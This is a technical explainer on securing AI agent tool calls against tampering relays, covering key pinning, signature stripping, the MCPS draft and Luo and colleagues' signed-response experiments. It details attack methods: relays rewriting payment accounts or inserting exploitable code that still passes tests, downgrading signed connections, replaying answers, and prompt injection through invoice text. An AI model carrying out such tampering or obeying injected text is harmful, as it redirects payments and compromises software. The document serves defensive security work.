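A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a name, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. TLS uses certificates to identify web servers, and a provider could use one for its signing key too. The relay can carry the certificate but can't alter it undetected, because the host program checks the signature with the authority's public key, which usually comes with the operating system. The host program also has to check the name, because anyone can get a genuine certificate for a domain of their own. A valid certificate for `relay.example` doesn't prove that a key belongs to `invoices.example`.

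Certificates make the host program depend on every authority it trusts. If an intruder at any one of them issues a false certificate for `invoices.example`, the host program will accept it.

The provider can also publish its key in a file on its own domain:

```json
{
  "keys": [
    { "kid": "invoice-2026", "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "…" }
  ]
}
```

The host program fetches this file over a direct TLS connection, and each signed answer includes the `kid`, or key identifier, of the key to look up. The file's address has to come from the program's own settings. If it came from the answer, the relay could point the program to a file on another domain.

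The host program can fetch the key directly even when the answer has to go through a relay. A company may need the relay for billing or for rules about tool calls, but neither applies to the key, a small public file that the host program reads once a day. An administrator could also download the file from another network.

Key pinning means storing in advance which key a source must use and refusing any other. The company might read the key's digest over the telephone or print it in the contract with the provider. Some programs instead pin the first key they receive, which is called trust on first use. If an attacker controls the relay at that point, the program pins the attacker's key and later rejects the genuine one.

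| Where the key comes from | Who could get a false key accepted | When the provider changes its key |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Anyone who controls the domain, or any trusted authority | The host program accepts the new certificate automatically |
| File on the provider's domain | The same people, and anyone who can edit the file | The host program fetches the file again |
| Pinned key | Anyone who can edit the company's settings, or who controlled the path when the program stored the key | Someone at the company has to approve the new key |

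Pinning a key looks worth the extra work for an agent that makes payments. A company with one invoice provider, for example, might have to approve a new key only once a year.

### Changing a key and withdrawing a stolen one

Suppose host programs keep their copy of the key file for up to 24 hours. If the provider replaces the old key and starts signing with the new one straight away, programs with an old copy will reject genuine answers for up to a day. A safer order is:

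1. Add the new key to the file, next to the old one.
2. Wait more than 24 hours, then start signing with the new key.
3. Remove the old key once nobody needs to check answers signed with it.

A host program that has pinned a provider's key needs another way to learn about its replacement. The provider could sign the new key with the old one, but then anyone who had stolen the old key could use it to approve a key of their own. It is better for the host to also pin a second key, which the provider keeps offline and uses only to approve new signing keys.

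To change a payment, a thief needs both the stolen key and control of a relay or some other place on the path. The host program then can't tell his answers from the server's. Suppose an intruder copies the key at 09:00 and the provider notices at 14:00. It's too late to protect payments made in those five hours, but the provider can revoke the key, which means telling everyone to stop trusting it. If the provider removes the key from the file, the change could take until 14:00 the next day to reach every host program. If the programs check a list of revoked keys every five minutes, the last of them stops trusting the key at about 14:05.

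The company will want to recheck those payments, using the host program's own record of when each answer arrived. If the provider is right about when the theft happened, the thief can't have forged any answer that arrived before 09:00.

A relay may also be able to block the revocation check. If the host program continues when it can't reach the revocation list, an attacker can keep using a stolen key by dropping just one message. If the program stops instead, an outage at the provider also stops the company's payments. Stopping seems clearly right for payments, since the invoice can usually wait an hour.

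### Signature stripping

Most tool servers don't sign their answers, so a host program that uses many tools has to accept unsigned answers from some of them. A relay can exploit this with an attack called signature stripping, in which it changes an account number in a signed answer from ACCT-1111 to ACCT-9999 and deletes the signature. The relay doesn't need to forge a signature, because the altered answer looks like one from a server that never signs.

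Whether it works depends on what the host program knew before the answer arrived:

| What arrives | The program doesn't know whether this server signs | The program knows that this server signs |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature | Accept | Accept |
| An invalid signature | Reject | Reject |
| No signature | Accept, or give up every unsigned tool | Reject |

In the middle column, the signature check stops an attacker only if they leave the old signature in place. Optional signing can still catch accidental damage, but it doesn't protect the company from deliberate tampering.

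The host program therefore needs its own record that `invoices.example` signs its responses, and a pinned key can serve as that record. Signatures have to cover error messages as well as ordinary answers. If the server signs only successful results, a relay can replace a signed "paid" with an unsigned error, and the agent may pay a second time.

If a program looks up the record online and treats a failure to fetch the key file as meaning that the server doesn't sign, a relay that can block the lookup can strip signatures again. When a lookup fails, the program should use the last record it had. The model should not be able to influence any of this, because an attacker can write "this server has stopped signing" into an invoice the model reads.

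With strict checking, if the provider releases a faulty update that drops its signatures, the agent will refuse every invoice, even legitimate ones, until someone fixes the update or confirms the accounts by telephone.

### What MCP authenticates today

The July 2026 release of MCP has a detailed system for deciding who may call a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases it on OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service. It works roughly like this:

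1. The host program calls the tool server without a credential, and the server refuses and points to an authorisation server.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server gives the host program an access token.
4. The host program puts the token in a header of every later request.
5. The tool server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this particular tool server.

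All of this protects the tool server from unauthorized clients. The client sends a token with its request, but the server attaches nothing comparable to its answer about INV-1042. A relay that terminates the TLS connection can also read the token, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that someone with a stolen token can send requests that look legitimate.

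Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Servers that communicate over HTTP should follow the protocol's authorisation rules if they support authorisation, while servers that run as local programs take their credentials from the environment. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for signing MCP messages, cites a TapAuth scan in which 41% of 518 production servers had no authentication.

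An answer can include a `serverInfo` field with the server's name and version. The server fills this in itself, and a relay could write any name there. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) tells developers not to rely on the field for security decisions, because the protocol doesn't verify it.

| Evidence | Who checks it | What it shows about the tool's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | The tool server | Nothing |
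| TLS certificate | The host program | Which machine is at the other end of the connection |
| `serverInfo` | Nobody | Nothing |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines no signature or MAC field for tool results. *Key Changes* (2026) lists more than 20 changes to the protocol, several of which tighten authorisation, but none adds such a field. The specification advises validating results but provides no key or check value for detecting tampering. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the US National Security Agency recommends signing and verifying MCP messages, but anyone who does so has to add the signatures themselves.

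Developers can add a signature to a result's `_meta` object, which may hold custom fields under a prefix they choose, such as `com.example/signature`. A host program that recognizes the field could check it, and others would ignore it. Because hosts can ignore the field, it is easy to add but also easy to strip.

MCP already has a rule against this kind of stripping in its authorisation flow. The authorisation server's reply, sent through the user's browser, may contain an `iss` field naming the server that issued it. The server can announce in its metadata that it always includes this field. If the field is missing, the client must reject the reply if the server has made that announcement, and carries on if it has announced nothing. Model Context Protocol adds that comparing `iss` with the expected name gives no protection if the client got that name from a source it hadn't validated. A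 rule for signed tool results could work the same way, with the announcement in a key file that the host program fetches directly.

Requiring everyone to use signatures would be much harder. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. A release of these kits that rejected unsigned responses would cut its users off from almost every existing server.

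### Passports and signed messages in MCPS

MCPS adds signatures to MCP without changing the underlying messages. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI Ltd published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The IETF's page for the March 2026 version lists it as an individual submission, with no publication stream and no responsible area director. The front page is marked "Standards Track", which is the status Sharif hopes it will get. A second version followed in August and expires in February 2027. Tool providers and agent developers don't have to support it.

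Each side has a credential that Sharif calls a passport. It contains a name, a public key, an expiry date and an origin (the web address where it is valid). A trust authority signs the passport, much as a certificate authority signs a certificate, and any organisation may run one.

To send the answer about INV-1042, the server adds one field to the message:

```json
{
  "mcps": {
    "version": "1.0",
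    "passport_id": "ap_660f…",
    "timestamp": "2026-10-07T09:30:00Z",
    "nonce": "b2c3…",
    "signature": "…"
  },
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": { "…": "…" }
}
```

It computes the signature in three steps:

1. Put the message without the `mcps` field into the canonical form of RFC 8785, and hash it with SHA-256.
2. Make a small object from this digest, the nonce, the passport's identifier and the time, and put that into canonical form too.
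3. Sign the result using ECDSA with the P-256 curve.

The host program repeats the first two steps and checks the signature with the key in the server's passport. Because the digest covers the complete message, the relay would break the signature by changing the account number in either of the two places where an MCP result gives it. Any addition also breaks the signature, even a harmless tracing field inserted by a gateway. AEX lets the client exclude such a field from a request digest, but MCPS has no similar option.

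Anyone can derive a second valid signature from an ECDSA signature. MCPS also specifies which of the two a signer must send, and it has receivers recognise repeated messages by their nonce rather than their bytes.

Relays can make the passport check fail. The host program must check that the origin in the server's passport matches the address it connected to. If it reaches the tool through `gateway.example`, it receives a passport for `invoices.example` and has to reject it. The gateway could present its own passport and sign the answers itself, but then the company would have to trust the gateway again. The check passes if the gateway keeps the server's address, as some company proxies do by installing their own certificate on the agent's machine.

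The rule also applies to clients. A server accepts a client's passport only if the passport names that server's address, so an agent that uses 20 tool servers on separate addresses apparently needs 20 passports.

### Replay protection in MCPS

The sender of each message chooses its nonce, and the receiver keeps a list of the nonces it has seen. The receiver rejects a message if the nonce is on the list or the timestamp is too old. The default age limit is 300 seconds, plus 60 seconds to allow for differences between the clocks.

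This stops a relay from delivering the same answer twice to the same host program. It doesn't tie the answer to the request, because the server's nonce doesn't depend on anything the client sent. Only the JSON-RPC `id` links the two, and ids often repeat.

The relay could therefore still make two agents pay the same invoice by replaying a three-minute-old "unpaid" answer. This works if the agents run on different machines and both requests have `id` 7, because the second machine has no record of the answer's nonce. Sharif allows several machines to share one list of nonces, which would stop this replay but wouldn't stop a relay from holding back an answer and delivering it for the first time in reply to a later request.

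The signature isn't tied to a recipient either, so a relay operator who is also a customer can request his own INV-1042 with the same `id` and pass the signed answer to the company.

Sharif offers an optional field that would catch this by tying the signature to one TLS connection. An answer that arrives over a different connection then fails the check. But an authorised relay always creates a second connection, so the field blocks authorised relays too. Signing a digest of the request and the customer's name, as in the envelope described earlier, would stop both attacks and still allow authorised relays.

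### Signed tool definitions

A tool's author can sign its definition with the key in the author's passport. The signature covers the tool's name, description and argument schema and, optionally, the address from which servers may offer it. Host programs should also pin the definition's digest. If the digest changes, at lower trust levels they ask the user by default, and at higher levels they refuse the tool.

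The signature lets a host program check the author on first contact, when hash pinning doesn't help because the host has no stored digest to compare. Sharif acknowledges that a malicious author can still sign a malicious description.

The draft describes the signature as covering the full tool object, but the list of signed fields omits the schema for the tool's output and the labels that describe its behaviour. An attacker could delete the label that marks a tool as read-only, and both the signature and the pinned digest would still match. The signature also does not cover the signing date, so a relay could offer a new customer an old definition that the author has since corrected, with today's date on it.

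### Trust levels and revocation in MCPS

MCPS has five levels, so that companies can adopt it gradually:

| Level | What the receiver requires |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. Passports that the holder signed himself also count as L0 |
| L1 | Signed messages, and a passport signed by any trust authority |
| L2 | Signed messages, and a passport from a trust authority whose root key the receiver has stored |
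| L3 | L2, plus valid signatures on tool definitions. The authority has checked that the holder controls the address |
| L4 | L3, plus passports on both sides and live revocation checks. The authority has audited the holder's security |

L1 gives little protection against an attacker because anyone may run a trust authority, so the relay's operator can start one and issue himself a passport. Other rules in the draft seem to prevent this by treating a passport from an unknown authority as L0, but then it is unclear which passports would reach L1 but not L2. For the invoice server, L3 looks like the lowest sensible level, since it is the first that requires the authority to have checked who controls `invoices.example`.

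Revocation checks are required only at L4. At L1 to L3, a receiver skips them unless the company has turned them on, so an attacker can keep using a stolen key until the passport expires. The passports in Sharif's examples are valid for about six months.

The revocation checks avoid some old mistakes. The trust authority has to sign its revocation answers, and a receiver that can't reach the authority must reject the passport unless it has a recent answer stored. The address for the check must come from the authority or the receiver's own settings, because otherwise a thief could name a server that always replies "active".

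The authority can either report the status of a single passport, with the time of the check, or publish a list of all revoked passports, with the time the list last changed. An attacker who controls the path to the list could serve a copy from before the theft, and the receiver couldn't be sure it was out of date, because a current list may also have gone unchanged for months. A signed expiry date on the list would fix this.

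An owner who reports a stolen key must include a digest of the old public key in the new passport. The digest identifies the old key but doesn't show who is making the request, since anyone can hash a public key. The trust authority still has to check who controls the domain, or a thief could request a replacement passport.

### Whether MCPS permits stripping

Sharif intends MCPS to work alongside clients and servers that don't support it. During MCP's opening handshake, the client and server each list their capabilities, including MCPS if they support it. If the server doesn't list MCPS, the host program either disconnects or continues at L0, depending on the minimum level in its settings.

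Suppose the company hasn't set a minimum.

1. The host program offers MCPS in its opening message.
2. The relay deletes the offer and forwards the rest.
3. The server takes the host program for an ordinary client and replies without mentioning MCPS.
4. The host program finds no MCPS in the reply and continues at L0.
5. From then on nobody signs anything, and the relay can write ACCT-9999 into any answer.

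A server may require a minimum level from its clients, and would then refuse the stripped request. This doesn't protect the host program if the relay's operator has his own passport, because he can use MCPS with the server and plain MCP with the company.

The draft includes a step meant to prevent this. After the handshake, each side hashes the opening messages as it sent or received them, signs the digest and sends it to the other. If the relay changed something, the digests differ and both sides disconnect. This works well when the relay leaves MCPS on and only weakens it, for instance by lowering the trust level from 4 to 1. But a host program that has fallen back to L0 doesn't check for a signed digest, so the connection continues without one. TLS has a similar final check, which works because a client never completes a connection without it.

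MCPS permits stripping by default, but a client setting prevents it. The company should set a minimum of L3 for `invoices.example` and could leave its unsigned weather tool at L0. The draft doesn't require clients to set a minimum or to remember which servers offered MCPS last time.

The August version of Sharif's draft also still depends on MCP's opening handshake, which the July 2026 release removed, according to Model Context Protocol. Under the new release, the client states its capabilities in every request and can ask for a server's capabilities through a separate call, `server/discover`. MCPS could probably move its offer and passports there. The signed digest of the handshake would need a new design, because servers may no longer rely on what a client said in an earlier request.

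### Signing the request instead of the answer

In MCPS, the host program signs its tool calls and the server signs its answers. A simpler system could sign only the calls and keep them in a log.

A signed request would stop a relay from changing INV-1042 to another invoice number on the way to the tool server. The signature doesn't cover the reply, so the relay could deliver the request unchanged and then replace the account number in the reply, and the logged request would still be correct.

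Suppose a company tests such a system with invalid requests, and the system rejects 99% of them. An attacker who could retry freely would need only about 100 attempts on average to get one accepted. If the invalid requests had altered contents or false signatures, a correct check would have rejected all of them, since the chance of passing by luck is negligible. The accepted requests might have had valid signatures and been invalid for another reason, such as being replayed or breaking a policy. The checking software might also have a fault, or skip the check under heavy load. The company should find out which of these happened, because a verifier that sometimes accepts altered data is broken, while a missed policy rule is little evidence of a problem with the signatures.

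A log of signed requests is useful after a loss only if edits to it can be detected. Linking the entries in a chain of digests, as AEX does with the pieces of a stream, lets anyone who has kept a later digest detect a deleted or altered entry. Someone outside the system has to keep that digest, because an attacker who controls the whole log can recompute the chain.

### Signatures that only the model provider can check

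Anthropic and Google already attach signatures to some of what their models produce. When a model reasons before calling a tool, the provider's API can return that reasoning, or an encrypted form of it, with a signature. Google also attaches such a signature to the tool call. The host program sends the reasoning and signatures back unchanged with the tool's result, and the provider checks them before the model continues. This lets the provider detect false reasoning that a customer, or anyone between the customer and the provider, has put into the model's history.

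The host program can't use these signatures to protect a payment, because it has no key to check them with. The provider both makes and checks the signatures, so a MAC would work equally well. The signatures also don't authenticate the tool's answer, which the provider receives from the host program and can't verify.

A relay in front of the model could even change the payment call without upsetting the provider's check:

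1. The model outputs a payment to ACCT-1111, and the provider attaches its signature.
2. The relay changes the destination to ACCT-9999 and forwards the call.
3. The host program makes the payment and sends the conversation back, including the altered call and the signature.
4. The relay restores ACCT-1111 before the provider sees it.

The provider then verifies exactly what it sent, even if its signature covers every argument of the call. The host program could have caught the change in the second step by comparing the destination with its own verified copy of the account number, or by checking a signature from the provider, if it had one it could verify.

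## An experiment with altered and signed model responses

In a May 2026 paper, Luo and colleagues built and tested a provider signature that the host program can check. The agent reaches the model provider's own API through a relay that the user chose. In their attack, the relay changes a field of the model's response that the agent will execute, such as a line of code or the destination of a payment. They measured the harm without signatures, then added signatures and ran the attack again.

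### How common dishonest relays are

Luo and colleagues ran their own relay, so their results show what a dishonest relay can do but not how many relays are dishonest. Liu, Shou and colleagues had already looked for dishonest relays in the field in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). They bought access to 28 paid relays from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code, or 2.1% of the total. Seventeen relays accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic. A signature can't detect that kind of theft, because the relay can read the data without changing it.

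Crosley (2026) explains in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the test counted a relay as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. A relay could also have behaved well during the test and badly afterwards, so nine is a minimum. But most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the sample left out enterprise relays, so the 2.1% rate is weak evidence about a gateway that a company runs for its own staff.

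Wu and colleagues found no confirmed injection in 1,686 relay responses to requests about code and software setup. They put the upper limit on the share of such responses containing an injection at 0.18%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9982¹⁶⁸⁶, or about 5%. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier count, because they tested only 20 relays. If 2.1% of relays inject code, a random sample of 20 will include none that do about 65% of the time.

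It is also unclear how many agents use relays. Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that "roughly 88 percent of mainstream agents" let users bring their own key, while their count of popular applications gives 23 out of 25, or 92%. The 88% is an average of three support scores, not a share of agents: 64.1% for coding agents, 100% for self-hosted platforms and 100% for agent frameworks. Full support earned a product one point and limited support half a point, and popular products counted for more. Both the 88% and the 92% measure only whether people could use a relay.

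When a relay alters a command, there may be nobody to notice. Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic passed through them. In 401 of the 440 sessions they observed with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the agent ran tool calls without asking the user first.

### Altered code that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues ran their attacks on new-api, a popular open-source relay program, with two open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1) and three closed ones (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In the coding tasks, each model had to solve a problem and pass public tests, which developers normally rely on. A hidden check then tested for the security weakness the attack was meant to introduce.

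The first set of issues came from Django, a framework for building websites. The relay could reliably make a harmful edit in 12 of the 18 issues, which gave 60 instances across the five models. In one issue, the agent fixed the bug correctly, but the relay changed another line so that text typed by one visitor could run as a program in another visitor's browser. All the unit tests still passed, whichever model wrote the fix.

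The second set was APPS, a collection of programming problems, with 100 problems for each model.

| | Django | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the public tests, no attack | 58.1% | 65.4% |
| Passed the public tests, with attack | 51.7% | 62.4% |
| Hidden check defeated, no attack | 10.5% | 0% of passing solutions |
| Hidden check defeated, with attack | 69.0% | 99.7% of passing solutions |

The APPS result is the clearer of the two. The percentages mean that 312 of 500 solutions passed the tests, and all but one of those 312 had the downgraded behaviour. A developer who accepted whatever passed the tests would have accepted nearly every altered solution.

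The Django figure of 69.0% also includes patches that failed the public tests, which a developer would probably have noticed. Since 69.0 and 51.7 add up to 120.7, at least 20.7% of instances both passed the public tests and defeated the hidden check, but the overlap could be much larger. The 69.0% figure also leaves out the six issues where the relay couldn't reliably make a harmful edit. If those counted as failed attacks, the rate would be 46%.

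Luo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 57.6% to 77.4% for the Django result. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the five models worked on the same 12 issues, so the instances are not independent. The 69.0% figure matches 40 out of 58 but no whole number out of 60. A later test in the paper also uses 58 altered Django patches, so two instances may have dropped out.

The text and the tables also give different figures for some baselines. Without an attack, the share of Django patches that pass the public tests is 58.1% in the table and 61.0% in the text. The success rate of ordinary prompt injection on APPS is 16.6% in the table and 12.4% in the text, perhaps because one counts only passing solutions and the other counts all tasks. These gaps are too small to explain the 58.5-point rise in the success rate on Django under the attack, but they matter for smaller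 effects. For example, the attack lowers the Django pass rate by 6.4 points according to the table and 9.3 points according to the text.

### Why the comparison with prompt injection is unequal

Agent Security Bench tests tool-using agents in ten roles. The relay redirected 89.1% of the benchmark's tasks on average, ranging from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. Prompt injection succeeded less often on the same benchmark, in 42.6% of tasks when the attacker's text was in the prompt and 28.1% when it was in a tool's output.

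The two attacks face different obstacles, so the comparison does not show that a relay is two or three times as dangerous. With prompt injection, the attacker has to get a model to follow instructions it was trained to refuse, while a relay changes the answer after the model has finished. The relay also needs a position on the path, whereas someone injecting a prompt may only need to send the company an invoice containing it. The comparison does show that training a model to resist prompt injection offers no protection against a relay.

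This would be true even for a perfectly safe model. Suppose an attacker's goal takes m tool calls and a suitable series of calls achieves it with probability ρ. If the probability that the agent fails to parse an altered call is at most δ for each call, the relay succeeds with probability at least ρ − mδ. With ρ = 0.95, m = 5 and δ = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.90. The model's behaviour doesn't appear in the formula because the relay discards what the model wrote.

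Checks on the agent's side did only a little better. Luo and colleagues tried several on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, office, Slack and travel tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. Without a defence, the relay succeeded in 74.6% of cases. Marking off untrusted text with delimiters reduced this to 52.9%, and repeating the user's instructions after that text reduced it to 52.0%. CaMeL, a system that restricts what untrusted data can influence, reduced it to 14.5%, but the rate rose to 50.1% once the relay adapted. With CaMeL, the agent also completed only 37.9% of its tasks, compared with 87.2% with no defence and no attack.

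For altered code, they tested detectors set to raise false alarms on at most 5% of honest responses. The best one, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught 30% of the APPS attacks and 9% of the Django attacks. The altered code was ordinary and valid, so detectors had little to find. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit in a filter that allowed only listed domains and packages. According to Crosley, it blocked every plain injection, with 1.0% false positives, but blocked no injections from an attacker who knew how it worked.

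The invoice agent's host program can still check a payment against its own verified copy of the account number. A coding agent has no verified copy of the code to check against, because the code didn't exist until the model wrote it.

### What sign-c signs

Luo and colleagues call their defence sign-c. It divides a response into two parts, the prose x and the part c that the agent executes, and protects c. It needs two extra programs. A gateway in front of the model holds the provider's private key, and a small local program beside the agent, called a shim, holds the matching public key.

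The part c contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the reason the model stopped writing. For the invoice agent, its canonical form might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool_calls": [
    {
      "id": "call_3",
      "name": "make_payment",
      "arguments": { "account": "ACCT-1111", "amount": 4800 }
    }
  ],
  "finish_reason": "tool_calls"
}
```

The gateway signs four values together:

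b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s identifies the session, t is the number of the turn within it, q is the request, κ puts data into canonical form, and H is a hash function. The steps are:

1. The gateway receives the request q, gets the model's response and signs b.
2. The relay forwards the response and the signature.
3. The shim computes b again from the session, the turn, the request it sent and the tool calls it received.
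4. The shim passes the tool calls to the agent only if the signature is valid and all four values match.

The session and turn serve as a nonce, provided the shim never reuses a session identifier. Liu and colleagues suggested a signed envelope with an actual nonce and the model's name but didn't build one.

For the payment call, the possible changes have these results:

| What the relay does | What the shim does |
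|---|---|
| Reorders the fields or changes the spacing | Accepts |
| Changes ACCT-1111 to ACCT-9999 | Rejects, because the digest of c differs |
| Sends a payment call from an earlier turn | Rejects, because the turn differs |
| Changes the request on the way to the model | Rejects, because the digest of q differs |
| Deletes the signature | Rejects, because it knows from its settings that this provider signs |
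| Changes the sentence "I will now pay Northfield Paper" | Accepts, because prose isn't signed |
| Drops the response | Has nothing to check, and the user sees a failure |

The shim also signs each request, and the gateway checks the signature before the model runs. Requests need this protection because a relay that rewrote them redirected 98.9% of the tasks in Agent Security Bench.

A second layer encrypts the body of each message between the shim and the gateway, leaving readable only the fields that the relay needs for routing, such as the model's name. This would stop a relay from collecting credentials that appear in the messages, which signatures can't do. It should also stop a relay from converting messages between providers' formats, because the relay couldn't read them. A company that needs such conversions would have to use the signatures without the encryption.

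### Why signing the whole response rejects honest traffic

Luo and colleagues tested whether signing the entire response is safer. They used 439 pairs of original and altered APPS responses and varied how much of the response the signature covered.

A signature over the exact bytes failed verification when an honest relay reordered one field. Canonicalising the response before signing fixed that, but if the signature also covered the prose, it failed whenever the relay reformatted the text. A signature that left out the tool calls detected none of the attacks. Signing only the canonical tool calls and the reason for stopping detected every attack without rejecting any honest response.

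This result partly follows from the design of the test. The attacks changed the tool calls, and the harmless edits changed only things that κ ignores, so a signature on exactly the tool calls was bound to do well. The result is still useful evidence that relay software makes edits that break simpler signatures.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of agents that pass signed lists of requirements to each other, describes the same drawback. If a harmless relay re-encodes the list, the receiver rejects it. The rejection is at least visible, whereas a requirement lost from an unsigned message might go unnoticed.

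By contrast, the Internet-Draft *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, August 2026) has the provider sign the exact bytes of the response and forbids the receiver from normalising them before verification. The signature therefore covers the prose too, and attackers can't exploit differences in how two programs canonicalise the same JSON. But every relay has to pass the response on unchanged.

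Flores is more lenient about requests. The provider signs a digest of the request it received, and if this doesn't match what the client sent, the client reports the difference but doesn't have to refuse the answer. Relays often add instructions or safety text for legitimate reasons. Accepting the answer seems sensible for a chat application behind a company gateway, but refusing looks better for a payment agent, because the added text could be an instruction to pay someone else.

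### Results with signatures switched on

With sign-c, the relay's success rate on AgentDojo fell from 74.6% to zero. When Luo and colleagues replayed the 353 altered APPS responses and 58 altered Django patches, the shim also rejected all of them, and it accepted the originals.

The agent completed 80.9% of its AgentDojo tasks with sign-c, compared with 87.2% without an attack. Success fell from 95.2% to 76.2% on the Slack tasks and from 81.2% to 75.0% on the banking tasks, and didn't change on the other two groups. The agent may have been unable to finish some tasks because rejecting an altered tool call doesn't recover the original. Chance could also explain some of the drop, since these groups are small. The fall on Slack amounts to four of 21 tasks.

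The shim falsely rejected none of 694 verified AgentDojo responses. By the calculation Wu and colleagues used, this is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43%. At that rate, an agent that called the model 100 times would have a 35% chance of at least one false rejection. But false rejections probably don't occur at random, because they depend on whether a given relay makes a change that κ can't handle. The result therefore applies mainly to relays that behave like the one in the test.

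The added time was small:

| Step | Median time, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Shim encrypts the request | 0.290 |
| Gateway signs the response | 1.960 |
| Shim decrypts the response | 0.132 |
| Shim verifies the signature | 0.589 |
| Total | 2.971 |

Signing and checking the request as well adds about 0.16 milliseconds. The Ed25519 signature itself takes only 0.057 milliseconds, so the gateway must spend most of its time on other work, such as preparing the data. The model took a median of 17.8 seconds to answer, and the total overhead is 0.0167% of that. The same overhead on a tool server that normally answers in 50 milliseconds would add about 6%, which still seems a small delay for protecting a payment.

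### What the tests leave open

The main results come from single runs. Repeating them would probably change the harm rates and the number of completed tasks by a few points. No attacks on signed tool calls succeeded, and repeated runs are unlikely to change that, because a relay would have to forge an Ed25519 signature.

The tests with honest traffic covered only reordered fields and changed spacing on new-api. Luo and colleagues designed κ to cope with streaming too, but didn't test that. Flores uses two signatures for each stream. The first arrives before the content and covers the provider, the model and the request, so the client can refuse a response before showing any of it. The second comes at the end and covers the content.

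They didn't test conversion between providers either, although this is one of the main reasons for using a relay. OpenAI's chat format puts a tool's arguments in a string that contains JSON, while Anthropic's uses a JSON object. The two formats also use different words for why the model stopped. For the signature to stay valid after conversion, κ has to produce the same bytes from both formats, and a small mistake would make the shim reject every converted response.

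If the prose is unsigned, a relay can change "I could not confirm this account, please check before approving" to "I have confirmed this account", and the signature on the payment call remains valid. Requiring a person to approve each payment doesn't help much if that person relies on the altered sentence. Some agents also execute code that they find in the prose, and for those agents, κ would have to cover that code too.

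The biggest obstacle is that the provider has to take part. Luo and colleagues ran the signing gateway on their own relay, but in ordinary use the provider has to run it, because a gateway run by anyone else would be another relay that the user has to trust. Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforced this kind of integrity between the client and the model. A provider could start without waiting for the others, since it only has to create one key pair and sign each response, and users who don't install the shim could ignore the signatures.

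Signed requests need more coordination, because the provider has to know each user's public key. That is feasible when users have their own accounts with the provider. But Xie and colleagues describe relays that choose a provider account from a shared pool and attach its credential to the request, so the provider may not know who the user is. They propose securing the relay without involving the provider, by running the relay inside hardware that can prove which program is running.

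## Proving what an API returned when the API does not sign

If the invoice server doesn't sign its answers, a direct TLS connection still protects each lookup. The host program knows which server answered and that nobody on the network changed ACCT-1111, but it can't prove this to anyone else.

Suppose a contractor's agent looks up invoices and passes the records to the company's payment agent. Only the contractor had the TLS connection to the API, so the payment agent can't tell whether the JSON it receives is what the API returned. A dishonest contractor could have written ACCT-9999 into it. An auditor who examines the payment a year later has the same problem with the company's files, which the company could have altered.

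Some cases are easy to solve. If the payment agent has its own access to the invoice server, it can repeat the lookup. If the company only fears that someone will alter its stored records before its own agent reads them again, the host program can add a MAC to each record on arrival and keep the key away from the storage. Neither method helps the auditor. Repeating the lookup could return a different answer, because Northfield Paper may have changed banks by the time of the audit. A MAC doesn't help because the company holds the key and could compute one for any record it liked.

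### Why a saved TLS session proves nothing

The contractor could not prove what the API returned by sending the company a recording of the whole session, even with the keys. The recording would contain the server's certificate and its signature on the handshake, but that signature covers only the connection setup. Both sides hold the keys that protect everything after it, so the contractor can put ACCT-9999 into the recorded answer, encrypt it again and compute a valid tag. TLSNotary, an open-source project that builds tools for this problem, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a client can "trivially generate fake transcripts".

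A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it, can't by itself prove what an API returned. In *DECO*, Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) consider having the client prove that the recorded messages decrypt to a certain text and carry valid tags. They reject this because the client can make valid tags for any text, so it could produce the same proof for a forged recording.

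*Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for making agents accountable, relies on a proof of this kind, which covers the server's certificate, the tag on the response and the agent's later use of the data. The paper argues that an attacker who modified the data would break the tag. This is true of an outsider, but the agent has the session key, so a dishonest agent could pass all of these checks unless someone else takes part in the session.

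### A gateway signs what it received

The simplest remedy is to let another party make the connection and vouch for the answer:

1. The contractor sends his request to a gateway.
2. The gateway opens a TLS connection to `invoices.example`, checks the certificate and forwards the request.
3. It decrypts the answer and signs a receipt containing the server's name, the request, the answer and the time.
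4. The payment agent, or an auditor a year later, checks the receipt with the gateway's public key.

The contractor can no longer change the account number, the invoice server needs no new software, and signing takes only milliseconds. But the gateway's operator can still write ACCT-9999 into a receipt and sign it. *AEX* acknowledges that its own attestations have the same limit, since a valid attestation from a malicious signer proves only that the signer made the statement.

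The value of a receipt depends on who runs the gateway. If the contractor runs it, the receipt is no better evidence than his word. If the company runs it, the payment agent can rely on the receipt, but in a dispute with the tool provider, the receipt would be only the company's own word. A receipt from an independent operator could convince both sides, but the operator would see the company's invoices and API key, and the contractor could bribe him.

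A company that runs its own gateway can make its receipts more convincing by sending its auditor a digest of them every evening. The company could still sign a false receipt on the day of the payment, but it couldn't invent one after discovering the loss.

### A notary who shares the key

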